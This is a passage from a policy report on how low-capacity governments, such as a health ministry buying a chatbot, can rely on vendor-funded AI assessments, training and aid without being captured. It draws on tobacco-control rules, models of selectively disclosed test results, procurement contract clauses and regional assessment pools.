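Even a course that passes this test can leave the ministry no more capable if the trained staff resign. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, note that big technology companies in richer countries pay salaries that organisations in poorer ones cannot match. Local banks and phone companies often pay more than a ministry too. A certificate makes it easier for staff to leave, and GSMA advertises the one it will offer regulators across the Americas until 2030 as "portable".

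If 30 percent of trained staff leave each year, about 34 percent remain after three years. If the ministry trained two people, there is a 43 percent chance that both will have left by then. If it trained six, the chance that all will have left is about 8 percent. It therefore makes sense to train several people to an adequate standard before making one an expert, and to keep the test questions and marking guides in the ministry's files.

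When trained officials leave, the effect on the ministry depends on where they go. An official who moves to the national university can still help the ministry and may teach her successors. If she joins the vendor, the ministry loses her skill, and her former colleagues now have a friend working for the company they deal with. Kwak counts 148 former staff of American financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, and thinks such moves help regulators see people in the industry as members of their own group.

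### Whether anyone else would teach them

Sponsors can reply that the courses would not exist without them. Demand exceeds supply, as applications to USTTI show. Rich governments accept the same help. Google, for example, has announced $15 million in grants for training American public servants in AI.

Organisations other than sponsors also train officials. ITU (2026) offers some free online courses. The Commonwealth Telecommunications Organisation teaches regulators, and its *2026/2027 Training Calendar* (2026) lists who requested each course. South Africa's regulator, for example, requested a five-day course on spectrum. Even in medicine, where companies have strong reasons to pay for training, a speaker at the *Cologne Consensus Conference* in 2015 said they funded about 33 percent of accredited courses worldwide.

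These alternatives still have some ties to industry. The ITU nominates officials for USTTI and pays their living costs. By 2016 it had sent 189 people from 53 countries. UN branding did not change who taught the Cairo course.

The reply is therefore more convincing about the number of training places than about what is taught. Donors with nothing to sell could replace the $595,000 in dues at USTTI fairly easily. Replacing the engineers whom the companies lend would be harder, since few people understand AI systems without working for someone who sells them. The best teachers for the health ministry may be doctors at its own medical school who have marked a few hundred of the chatbot's answers.

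## Whether a conflicted assessment is better than none

Until those doctors are ready, the vendor's report may be all the ministry has. The usual defence of relying on it goes like this:

1. The ministry cannot assess the chatbot itself.
2. A party with an interest in the result will assess it.
3. Some information is better than none.
4. So the ministry should accept that party's assessment.

Accepting a conflicted assessment could mean only reading it, which commits the ministry to nothing, or buying the chatbot because of it, which may lead to patients' deaths.

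### Whether the ministry is really helpless

An essay published by the American think tank Brookings describes how hard it is to test AI models in Africa. In a survey of African data scientists, 95 percent worked on ordinary laptops or relied on free online tools with tight limits. Developers were sceptical when Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, asked for access to their models. These obstacles rule out many specialist tests, but nurses can still make the 60 test calls in Hausa.

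The same essay proposes that African evaluators specialise in what foreign laboratories neglect, such as testing in African languages, and offer that skill in return for access. A state that can do one step of an assessment well may therefore get help with the others.

The argument also depends on the vendor being willing to assess its systems, which is not certain. The announcements of Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda named nobody who would evaluate the systems. Even a vendor that does run tests may not run them in Hausa.

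### What the vendor's report is worth

The value of information is how much it improves people's decisions on average. In the earlier invented example, the chatbot has a 0.6 chance of being safe before any test, and a safe system passes the test 95 percent of the time and an unsafe one 10 percent. If deploying a safe chatbot is worth +10, deploying an unsafe one −20, and waiting 0, then deploying without a test is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so the ministry should wait.

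With one honest test, the ministry deploys after a pass and waits after a fail:

0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.10 × 20 = 5.7 − 0.8 = 4.9

Perfect knowledge would be worth 6, so one honest test supplies most of it. If the vendor may secretly run the test up to *n* times and shows only a pass, deploying after every pass is worth:

6 × (1 − 0.05ⁿ) − 8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Tries the vendor allows itself | Chance the chatbot is safe, given a pass | Value to a ministry that believes the report | Value to a ministry that discounts it fully |
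|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 13 | 0.668 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 14 | 0.660 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.63 | −1.0 | 0 |

The value turns negative at 14 tries. An unsafe chatbot does twice as much harm as a safe one does good, so the ministry should deploy a chatbot only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be safe. After a pass, that likelihood is just above two-thirds with 13 tries and just below it with 14. With 14 tries, about three-quarters of unsafe chatbots get a pass, and the harm they do outweighs the good done by the safe ones.

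With 14 or more tries, a ministry that trusts the report does worse than it would with no report. As the number of tries grows, its loss approaches 2, the loss from deploying with no test. A ministry that knows what the vendor is doing ignores the pass and waits, as it would have done without a report.

Some information is at least as good as none for a reader who knows how the tester produced it and is free to ignore it, but a reader who cannot ignore it may be worse off even if it is accurate. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) models a seller who gives away part of its information in order to sell the rest. The free part leaves the buyer worse off before any purchase, by at least as much as the seller gains in revenue. This assumes that the buyer cannot refuse the free part, for example because the seller can show it directly to a judge. A vendor that told newspapers its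 system had passed a test might put the ministry in a similar position, since the cabinet and the public would read the news whatever the ministry thought of the test.

The ministry rarely knows how many tests the vendor ran. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who runs one public experiment and may then run more in private and show only the good results. If the reader knows how many extra experiments the sender could run, the sender can run and publish them all to prove it has hidden nothing. When the reader doesn't know, suspicion can leave even the sender worse off. Such suspicion is reasonable even in medicine, where companies are legally required to report results. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 trials due to report results to the American drug regulator, of which only 41 percent did so on time.

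In the invented example, suppose that some vendors test once and the rest keep testing until they pass. Deploying after a pass is still worthwhile if at least 29 percent of vendors test only once, so the ministry can tolerate considerable doubt about vendors' honesty.

Testing the wrong thing can do more damage than hiding tries at a relevant test. Suppose the unsafe chatbots are the ones that fail in Hausa, and an honest university tests them once in English, where they pass 95 percent of the time like the rest. A ministry that believes the result loses 1.9 on average, more than it would lose by believing a vendor that hid 20 tries at a relevant test. If missing emergencies in Hausa is the only fault that matters, the nurses' 60 calls are worth about 5.9.

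### When waiting costs lives

The +10 already includes the benefit to patients whom a safe chatbot would have helped while the ministry waited. But waiting can be worse than 0 if conditions are getting worse, for example because an epidemic has closed the clinics and callers have nobody else to ask.

If waiting is worth −1, the chance of safety needed to justify deployment falls from 0.67 to 0.63, and a pass stays useful until the vendor allows itself 20 tries. At −2, the required chance is 0.6, which equals the ministry's initial estimate, so even the weakest pass is enough. Below −2, the ministry should deploy without any test, so extreme urgency supports deploying the chatbot without making the vendor's report any more useful.

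The report can still help in an emergency if the vendor has no pass to show. If waiting is valued at −5 and the vendor can try up to ten times, this happens about 14 percent of the time, almost always because the chatbot is unsafe. Holding back in those cases is worth 2.1 on average, but the ministry gains this only if it knows that the vendor tested and treats the lack of a pass as a failure.

The length of the delay also matters. If nurses can make their 60 calls in a week, the ministry should weigh relying on the vendor's report against waiting a week, and few emergencies are so urgent that guessing is better.

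### Whether a favourable report stops the next one

The calculation so far assumes that no other test will follow the report, but the report's effect on later tests could matter more than its content. A ministry that believes the pass is honest would expect a second, independent test to add only 0.7, which may be less than the test costs. If the vendor actually allowed itself ten tries, the second test would add 5.1, so a misleading pass could lead the ministry to skip a test worth much more than it expected.

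This is called crowding out, and the damage can be large. If the vendor's report, worth 0.8, always stops the ministry from commissioning an honest test worth 4.9, the report leaves the ministry worse off whenever it would otherwise have had more than about a one in six chance of commissioning that test.

The evidence that this happens is indirect. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental schemes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The ministry's situation is similar, though the officials in the study were judging pollution rules, not deciding whether to pay for a test.

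Ministries may also wait for one another to check an assessment. In the model in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025), a reader who expects to learn from someone else's check has less reason to make one. Under some conditions, making checks cheaper leaves every reader worse informed, because the sender publishes less and the extra checks do not make up for it. The sender pays for whatever it publishes, so the result applies best to vendors who find testing expensive.

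Medicine offers evidence on both sides. *COVID-19 prevention and treatment*, a review of the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, argues that premature official recommendations made it harder to recruit patients for trials, several of which stopped early. Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023), in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*, reply to a similar claim about treatments that the American regulator had authorised for emergency use. They report two randomised trials of blood plasma from recovered patients before its authorisation and 18 after, and suggest that authorisation drew researchers' attention to the treatment. But trials take months, so more would have appeared later in the pandemic anyway, and we cannot tell from these figures how many.

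The closest evidence about AI comes from a survey of American hospitals. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, 61 percent of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, and better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do so. Hospitals that buy a model may skip the check because they trust the seller's assurances or because they lack the staff. It is plausible, but still conjecture, that a vendor's report would stop a health ministry from testing a chatbot.

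### Whether it makes a weak decision look sound

A report can also lead people to accept a decision as properly made, whether or not the decision is right. In March 2020 the American drug regulator authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in hospitals. News outlets and President Trump called this an "approval". *Transparency too little, too late?*, an article on Canada's drug regulator, says this description gave people too much confidence that the drug was safe and effective. The American regulator withdrew the authorisation in June, after randomised trials had found no benefit.

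Certificates do not always have this effect on a product's users. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance, most of them through an automated adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified the adviser, some read that mathematicians had proved it would respect their preferences, and others received no assurance. The assurances barely affected how much people trusted the adviser. News that an investment had succeeded or failed affected trust much more.

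Patients may therefore care little about the vendor's report compared with what the chatbot told their neighbour. The report is more likely to influence people who never call the chatbot, such as members of parliament and journalists, who can see that an assessment exists but not how many tests it included. That too is conjecture, since the 520 participants were choosing for themselves, not judging a government's decision.

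### Whether it weakens claims after harm

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed over 250 people. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reported that the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions, three weeks before the fire. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows. The owners' lawyer nevertheless cited the certificate in their defence, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer.

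RINA (2018) replied that the factory met the standard when RINA audited it, two months before the fire. An auditor can nearly always give this answer, and it would be even easier to give about a chatbot that the vendor updates every few weeks. Campaigners quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argue that the certificate also left the owners and their main customer, the German retailer KiK, with no incentive to make the factory safer.

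An assessment can also give victims another party to pursue. The families and their allies filed a complaint against RINA in Italy. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to them, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. The certificate was used as a defence, but the case does not prove that it defeated anyone's claim. A German court dismissed a suit against KiK in 2019 because the plaintiffs had filed too late.

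A California AI bill was for a time explicitly intended to weaken such claims. Under the proposal described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies could volunteer for certification by an independent body in exchange for protection from some liability. Under an early version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the version that became law in September 2026 dropped this. An audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim, and the state must declare that it is not endorsing any AI system. The company may still pay its own auditor if the fee does not depend on the result.

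A low-capacity state whose courts have never heard an AI case has no such rule. A grieving family might face a vendor that points to its report and a ministry that says it relied on the report in good faith. No ruling cited here shows how a court would respond, so the risk is speculative, but the ministry can reduce it by not calling the report an approval.

### Accepting, refusing and hurrying

Chinasa Okolo, a researcher based in Washington, criticised companies' influence on African AI policy in the Pan African Review. In Digital Cognoscente's *A Lesson for the Global Majority on External AI Influence*, however, Okolo is "not completely opposed" to corporate or philanthropic partnerships, because in many countries, especially in Africa, they are the main reliable source of funds for AI research. Okolo's condition is that governments accept them cautiously and put local priorities first.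 In the Pan African Review article, Okolo warns that such support invites capture if there are no safeguards.

This position is about research and development, and extending it to assessments would be a mistake. A company that pays for a safety report on its own chatbot has a stake in what the report concludes, which it need not have when it pays for a university's work on Hausa speech recognition.

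Tobacco control has the firmest rules against accepting help from parties with a conflict of interest. Guidelines under WHO's tobacco treaty tell governments to reject any help or draft laws the industry offers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares big technology companies' funding of AI research to tobacco companies' funding of health research. It also criticises a paper calling for "evidence-based AI policy" because five of its seventeen authors, including a Meta vice president, had not disclosed their ties to industry.

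The comparison with tobacco companies is a good reason to demand disclosure but a weaker reason to refuse all help. A health ministry doesn't need a cigarette company's data to decide whether to give patients cigarettes, but it may have good reason to want a chatbot, and only the vendor can supply the logs and test results. If the ministry refused them, it would have less evidence to test with.

Those who want quick adoption, including the World Bank in the more hopeful parts of its 2026 report, stress the lives lost to delay. Paneth and colleagues make this case forcefully for plasma. In the two early trials, 14 of 94 treated patients died, compared with 23 of 93 others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They argue that many Americans are alive because the regulator did not wait, and that a later, much larger trial found no benefit because it treated patients too late.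 However, two of them had worked on the studies that supported early use, so they have a stake in the conclusion. Hydroxychloroquine had also looked promising before larger trials found no benefit.

In neither example is the choice only between waiting and trusting. *Lessons learned from the conduct of inpatient clinical trials in a pandemic* reports that teams ran large, rigorous trials fast enough to guide treatment, and advises doctors not to use unproven drugs outside such trials. More than 94,000 Americans received plasma through a programme that did not assign it at random, so researchers had to infer its effect from how much antibody each patient happened to get. A ministry in a hurry could choose at random which districts get the chatbot first, and Rwanda could do the same with its 1,000 clinics.

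## Rules that keep help apart from the helper's interest

A ministry that uses outside help needs rules to keep the helper from deciding the result. A helper can influence the result by writing the law, paying the assessor, keeping the arrangement private, or controlling the system after the ministry has bought it. To prevent this, a state can refuse the help, pay the assessor through a neutral party, publish the arrangement, or write its rights into the contract. Several states can also share the work so that each needs less help.

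### Refusing what the industry drafts

Tobacco control has the strictest rules. Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires the treaty's 183 parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?* (Ralston, Bialous and Collin, 2022) describes the treaty as the only one of its kind that sets out to manage the risks from a named industry.

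The parties also agreed on guidelines, which WHO (2013) published. A state that follows them refuses the industry's help and draft laws, and doesn't accept a voluntary code in place of a law it can enforce. Its officials meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, in public if possible, and take no gifts, payments or services. The article is binding, but the guidelines only encourage these steps.

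Compliance with Article 5.3 is patchy. Of the 129 parties that submitted reports in 2025, 44 percent had measures to limit unnecessary contact with the industry, and a quarter mentioned significant progress on the article, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025). The shares among all parties are probably lower, since states that do little have less reason to report. An earlier count by Fooks and colleagues, cited in *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, found that parties had carried out 16 percent of the recommendations.

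*Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) compiles scores from civil-society groups in 100 countries. Of the 90 countries with an earlier score, 46 had worse scores and 34 had better ones. Campaigners do the scoring, and Bloomberg Philanthropies and the Gates Foundation support the publisher, so the scores are probably somewhat pessimistic. The individual cases are harder to dismiss. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying plain cigarette packets by three years, and the anti-corruption commission released documents showing that the members had copied lobbyists' justifications into the bill. A Brazilian senator admitted that the industry had helped draft a bill to legalise e-cigarettes.

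Codes of conduct often don't cover legislators. Canada's 2024 guidance applies to about 350,000 federal officials but exempts members of parliament. Uganda put Article 5.3 into its tobacco law, but officials have spent almost ten years drafting the regulations, and in 2025 a parliamentary committee invited British American Tobacco Uganda to comment on tobacco taxes. *‘That is a Ministry of Health thing’*, a study of Uganda, links weak compliance to poor coordination between ministries. An AI rule would have the same problem if it bound only the health ministry, because the communications ministry may write the AI strategy and the finance ministry may negotiate the loan.

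Running such a rule takes few resources. *Implementing the World Health Organization - Framework Convention on Tobacco Control Article 5.3* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers 17 Indian states with their own versions of the rule, mostly orders from senior health officials. Many of the orders called for an oversight committee, but only six of these committees had met or taken any action (seven in the paper's table). Eight states had nevertheless acted on violations, usually by letter. In Tamil Nadu, a letter to schools ended the tobacco industry's support for a spelling competition. In Karnataka, letters ended most of the industry's partnerships with public bodies.

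The Indian officials' complaints show that a low-capacity state would need three things to run the rule, namely an order from someone senior enough for other departments to obey, a definition of the industry, and a known place to send complaints. Some officials didn't know whether retailers counted as part of the industry. In two states, participants said companies had turned from senior officials to junior ones, sometimes through front groups. The evidence comes mainly from people who run or support the policies, and some of the researchers work for Vital Strategies, a health organisation active in tobacco control.

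### Whether AI is enough like tobacco

The guidelines assume an irreconcilable conflict between the tobacco industry and public health, because the industry's product is addictive and kills. But the chatbot vendor's interests only partly conflict with the ministry's, because the vendor can sell a safe chatbot and may do better if the chatbot works.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, argue that the industries behave alike, and they want binding rules on contacts between governments and AI companies. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three AI summits. The most common group of patterns includes the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Companies have an interest in making that claim, but it can also be honest, and sometimes correct. The count is therefore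 a better measure of how often the industry's case appears than of how often a government gave in.

Infant formula may be a closer comparison than tobacco. Some babies need it, as some patients may need the chatbot, so the companies that make it can't be treated only as enemies of public health. But free supplies in maternity wards can lead mothers to stop breastfeeding and then depend on a product they must buy. WHO's 1981 marketing code therefore restricts gifts and samples, and in 1994 WHO's member states called for an end to free or subsidised supplies throughout the health system. Software supplied for free can create a similar dependence if a ministry builds its service around it.

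The tobacco guidelines are a good model for who should write the rules, though not for whether governments should talk to the company at all.

| Tobacco guideline | For the chatbot's vendor |
|---|---|
| Refuse laws and policies that the industry drafts | Keep, but let the vendor comment in public on the ministry's draft |
| Meet the industry only when strictly necessary | Too strict, because the ministry must deal with its supplier |
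| Publish records of meetings | Keep |
| Keep industry staff off bodies that set policy | Keep, but let them give evidence |
| Accept no gifts, payments or services | Keep for officials, and require a published contract for gifts to the ministry |
| Require accurate information from the industry | Keep, and extend to failed tests |

As the last row shows, even the parties to the tobacco treaty want the companies' information, but they demand it as regulators instead of accepting it as a favour.

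### Paying the assessor from a common fund

Refusing the vendor's drafts does not make its test reports more reliable. For that, the ministry can bar the vendor from choosing or paying the assessor. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, after the experiment there reduced false reports.

Italy requires drug companies to pay 5 percent of their spending on promotion into a fund. The national medicines agency uses part of it for independent research, including trials that companies have little reason to run. The companies don't choose the research questions or the researchers.

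The United States considered something similar for credit ratings after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to rate certain new securities, so that the banks selling them could no longer choose the agency. The final law replaced this with a study, and the board was never created. Opponents of such schemes argue that an agency with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. The back-checks and accuracy bonus in Gujarat are the best answer to this serious objection, because they give assessors a reason to be accurate rather than to please someone.

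The health ministry could charge each bidder a fee proportional to the contract's value and have the national audit office hold the money. The audit office would draw an assessor by lot in public, excluding anyone who had worked for a bidder in the previous two years, and pay the assessor a flat sum.

The marking is affordable. If two doctors each marked the same 2,000 test conversations at five minutes apiece, the work would take 333 hours and cost about $5,000 at $15 an hour. Having a third doctor re-mark a fifth of them would add about $500. If the ministry had borrowed $20 million for the project, 0.1 percent of the loan would cover both and leave $14,500 for organising the test.

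If a small country has only two qualified assessors, the draw achieves little because the vendor can try to win over both. The flat fee and the repeated marking then matter more. A medical school in a neighbouring country with the same language could also join the draw.

### Publishing the arrangement

Publishing agreements, drafts and the names of funders costs even less. Since 2011, a public contract in Slovakia has generally taken effect only after the government publishes it online, and it lapses if that doesn't happen within three months. The state needs a website and judges willing to apply the rule. Nobody has to request the contract, and an official who wants it to take effect has a reason to publish it. For AI, the rule should also cover memoranda and gifts, which may not legally count as contracts. Such a rule would have let Rwandans read their government's agreement with Anthropic.

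Botswana's tobacco law requires disclosure of the agenda, attendance and outcome of meetings with the industry. Nigeria also has mandatory rules, but Assunta reports that most of its agencies don't follow them. Rules on meetings are harder to enforce than Slovakia's rule on contracts, perhaps because an unpublished meeting has no legal effect that a court could cancel.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes the norms for disclosing industry funding of technology research as lenient, and notes that companies also restrict access to data that policymakers need. A ministry can set its own norm by refusing to consider any study or test report that doesn't name its funders.

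Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar, helped by advisers who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Without disclosure, these advisers suggested about $20 on average, compared with about $16 from advisers who were paid for accuracy. When the guessers were told about the conflict, the conflicted advisers suggested about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than guessers who were not told.

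The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. Either could happen with a vendor that writes "funded by the manufacturer" at the top of its report. In other experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The Burden of Disclosure*, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. A ministry should therefore have its own staff list the conflicts, and should make its decision without the vendor in the room.

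Disclosure can also make readers too sceptical. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trial and the funder. The odds of a doctor prescribing a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had, and the difference was as large for rigorous trials as for poor ones. An official who rejects a good field trial because a vendor paid for it makes the same mistake.

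Disclosure works better when the reader can act on it. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found in a similar experiment that disclosure reduced biased advice if recipients could penalise the adviser, even at a cost to themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that transparency needs independent verification, because tobacco companies misled the public even when the evidence was available. A ministry that publishes a vendor's test report should also repeat part of the test.

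### Clauses for the chatbot contract

A ministry can negotiate a contract that gives it the right to repeat the test. Otherwise the vendor's standard terms apply, and these can be restrictive. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then banned customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent, and other database companies copied what became known as the DeWitt clause. An AI vendor could put the same restriction on safety test results.

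Buyers have started to write terms of their own. The city of Amsterdam drafted standard clauses for buying algorithms, and the EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI grew partly out of that work. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research organisations, is preparing guidelines on procurement. A ministry outside Europe can borrow from the EU text but should not copy it whole, because it relies on definitions and duties in a law that may not bind the vendor. For the health chatbot, a short list might read:

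1. **Tests.** The vendor gives the ministry a complete list of the safety tests it has run on this system, including failed and abandoned ones, and a senior officer signs it.
2. **Retesting.** The ministry, or anyone it appoints, may test the live service at any time, without notice or charge.
3. **Publication.** The ministry may publish any test result. The vendor has 14 days to comment and no veto.
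4. **Changes.** The vendor gives 60 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions or its filters, and keeps the old version running until the ministry has tested the new one. It may make urgent security repairs at once if it reports them within 24 hours.
5. **Incidents.** The vendor reports any death or serious injury linked to the service within 24 hours, and any similar fault it finds in another country within 72 hours.
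6. **Records.** The ministry receives a copy of all conversation records every month, in a format that other software can read.
7. **Leaving.** The ministry may end the contract without penalty if the service fails the agreed test twice in a row. The vendor then keeps it running for up to six months while the ministry replaces it.
8. **Money.** The ministry holds back a fifth of each payment until the vendor has met clauses 1 to 6 for that period.

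The sixth clause avoids the American limits on giving personal communications to foreign authorities, because the ministry already holds its own copy. With the eighth, the ministry doesn't have to sue a foreign company over every late report.

The seventh rule requires two failures because a good chatbot will sometimes fail a single test. If nurses repeat their 60-case Hausa test every month and count eight or more misses as a failure, a chatbot that catches 95 percent of emergencies has about an 11 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. If they immediately retest with new cases after a failure, the chance of failing both tests at some point in the year drops to about one in a thousand. A chatbot that catches only 75 percent would fail both tests about 98 percent of the time.

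The ministry needs a contract manager who tracks deadlines and has the authority to withhold money. The vendor will probably charge more, and a small ministry may find no vendor that accepts every clause. In that case, the rights to retest, publish and leave are the last it should give up. Those rights let it find a fault, warn others and stop using the service, even if the vendor tells it nothing.

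### Sharing the work in African medicines regulation

The clauses would be harder to refuse if several ministries asked for the same ones, and the ministries could also share the testing. The medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia have reviewed medicines together since 2013, in a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. One regulator leads the review, another checks it, and assessors from all the members meet to agree on a recommendation. Each country then makes its own decision, so the scheme is a form of reliance, not recognition of another regulator's decision.

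The East African Community launched a similar programme in 2012. Jane Mashingia and colleagues (2020) report that joint review cut registration times from about two years to between 8 and 14 months. Mashingia worked for the Community, and firms may have submitted their easier products, but the gain is large. The main delay moved to the end, because a company with a favourable joint recommendation still had to apply to each national regulator, and some were slow. Time saved by a joint AI test could be lost in the same way if every ministry then started its own procurement from scratch.

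The African Medicines Agency is meant to coordinate this work across the continent. The African Union adopted its treaty in 2019, and it came into force in November 2021. Rwanda hosts the agency, whose first director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, was appointed in 2025 after running Ghana's regulator. Her appointment came more than six years after the treaty was adopted, even though most members already had medicines regulators. A continental AI assessor would have fewer national regulators to build on.

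A smaller pool could begin sooner. If twelve states each paid $25,000 a year, they could employ five assessors at $60,000 each, a team that none of them could easily afford alone. The assessors would gain experience faster because they would see every system that any member wanted to buy. They would need local partners, since a team in Nairobi, for example, cannot judge answers in Hausa.

### Regional AI bodies and the UN

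Governments have many schemes for cooperating on AI, but few shared assessors. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, which Okolo and Raji describe as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding instrument. ASEAN's guide is also voluntary. Neither provides a joint review that member states can use when they buy an AI system.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI comes closer to what the health ministry needs. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) covers its launch in New Delhi in February. The founders include Digital Futures Lab and a research centre at IIT Madras in India, and ITS Rio in Brazil. Their first five projects include the procurement guidelines, tests in several languages and evaluations of health information systems.

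At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such tests should catch. In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", and an AI system could miss the emergency. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried that networks were starting up in Africa, in China and through the UN at the same time. Small states don't have enough experts to send to all of them.

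In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they also wanted countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call.

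Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November, along with nine companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for test methods and results. A ministry in Freetown could then look up a model before buying a service built on it. But the declaration doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive, and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It concentrates on dangerous misuse and loss of control, so the repository may contain little about models that miss emergencies described in Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language.

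In July, 170 countries took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs Partnership on AI, led its work on safety. Their article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), proposes a common baseline for safety and a trust fund like the one for the UN's climate science panel, which mainly helps experts from developing countries take part in the panel's work. A similar fund for AI would help small states join the discussions, but it wouldn't pay anyone to test a chatbot. The planned Global Fund for AI could pay for testing, and Dias recommends making safety assessment a core part of it.

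### Who pays for the pool

A pool can bring back the conflict of interest it was meant to remove. In 2022 European donors and the Gates Foundation promised more than €100 million over five years for the African Medicines Agency and related work. The conflict is fairly mild for medicines, because these donors mostly want safe and affordable drugs. But in AI the Gates Foundation is also OpenAI's partner in the clinics programme that began in Rwanda, so a pool it funded would be judging its own funder's project if it had to assess that programme. Microsoft was on the panel that launched the Global South network, and Digital Watch reports that it and other industry partners committed to investing in infrastructure and sharing data.

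WHO's prequalification scheme suggests that an assessor can accept money from vendors and donors without compromising its work, if the payers can't choose the assessor. A pool for AI assessment could also cap each donor's share at a quarter of the budget. If the largest donor then left in anger, the pool would lose at most a quarter of its budget, whereas a pool with one donor would close. Members' fees should pay for the core team, even if those fees are small, because staff who answer to member ministries have less reason to please a foundation.

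Vendors could fund the pool through a compulsory fee for each assessment, like the fees drug makers pay. Gifts are worse because a vendor can stop them after a bad result. Free computing time is also a gift, so the pool should be able to run its tests on another company's machines.

### Retaliation, budgets and officials

A small state with a good pool may still fear punishment for using the pool's findings. Dias notes that the EU's AI Act provoked threats of tariffs, and that most developing economies lack the leverage to withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. The American testing centre's mandate includes opposing foreign rules that it considers burdensome.

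Uruguay faced a legal version of this threat over tobacco. In 2010 Philip Morris brought a claim against its cigarette-packet rules under an investment treaty, at the World Bank Group's centre for investment disputes. The tribunal rejected the claim in 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. The case took six years, and Bloomberg Philanthropies helped Uruguay with its legal costs. In 2015 Bloomberg and the Gates Foundation set up a $4 million fund to help other countries in the same position. Adding a shared legal fund for AI rules to a regional pool would be cheap, and the fund's existence alone might discourage weak claims.

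A state can also reduce the risk by requiring test results as a buyer instead of a regulator. A law that makes every AI company hand over its results invites a trade complaint, while a clause in the ministry's own contract affects only a supplier that agreed to it. World trade rules also exempt most government purchasing unless a country has signed a separate agreement on it, and few poor countries have. A powerful government could still threaten tariffs, but it would have a harder time justifying them, and it would find it harder to single out one state if twelve used the same clause.

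Budgets are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because the first rules are also the cheapest. Refusing drafts, publishing contracts and adding clauses take a few officials and almost no equipment. Dias reports that governments often think safety assessment slows AI adoption, and that poor countries have more urgent priorities such as hunger. The clause on leaving may persuade a finance minister more easily, since it also protects the country from a price rise.

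The hardest obstacle is an official who gains from the deal. Assunta found that a senior finance ministry official in Bangladesh was also a director of British American Tobacco's local company. In at least 17 countries, senior officials moved to the tobacco industry, and in April 2025 a former principal secretary to Pakistan's prime minister became chairman of Pakistan Tobacco Company. Nepal makes retired officials wait five years before joining the industry.

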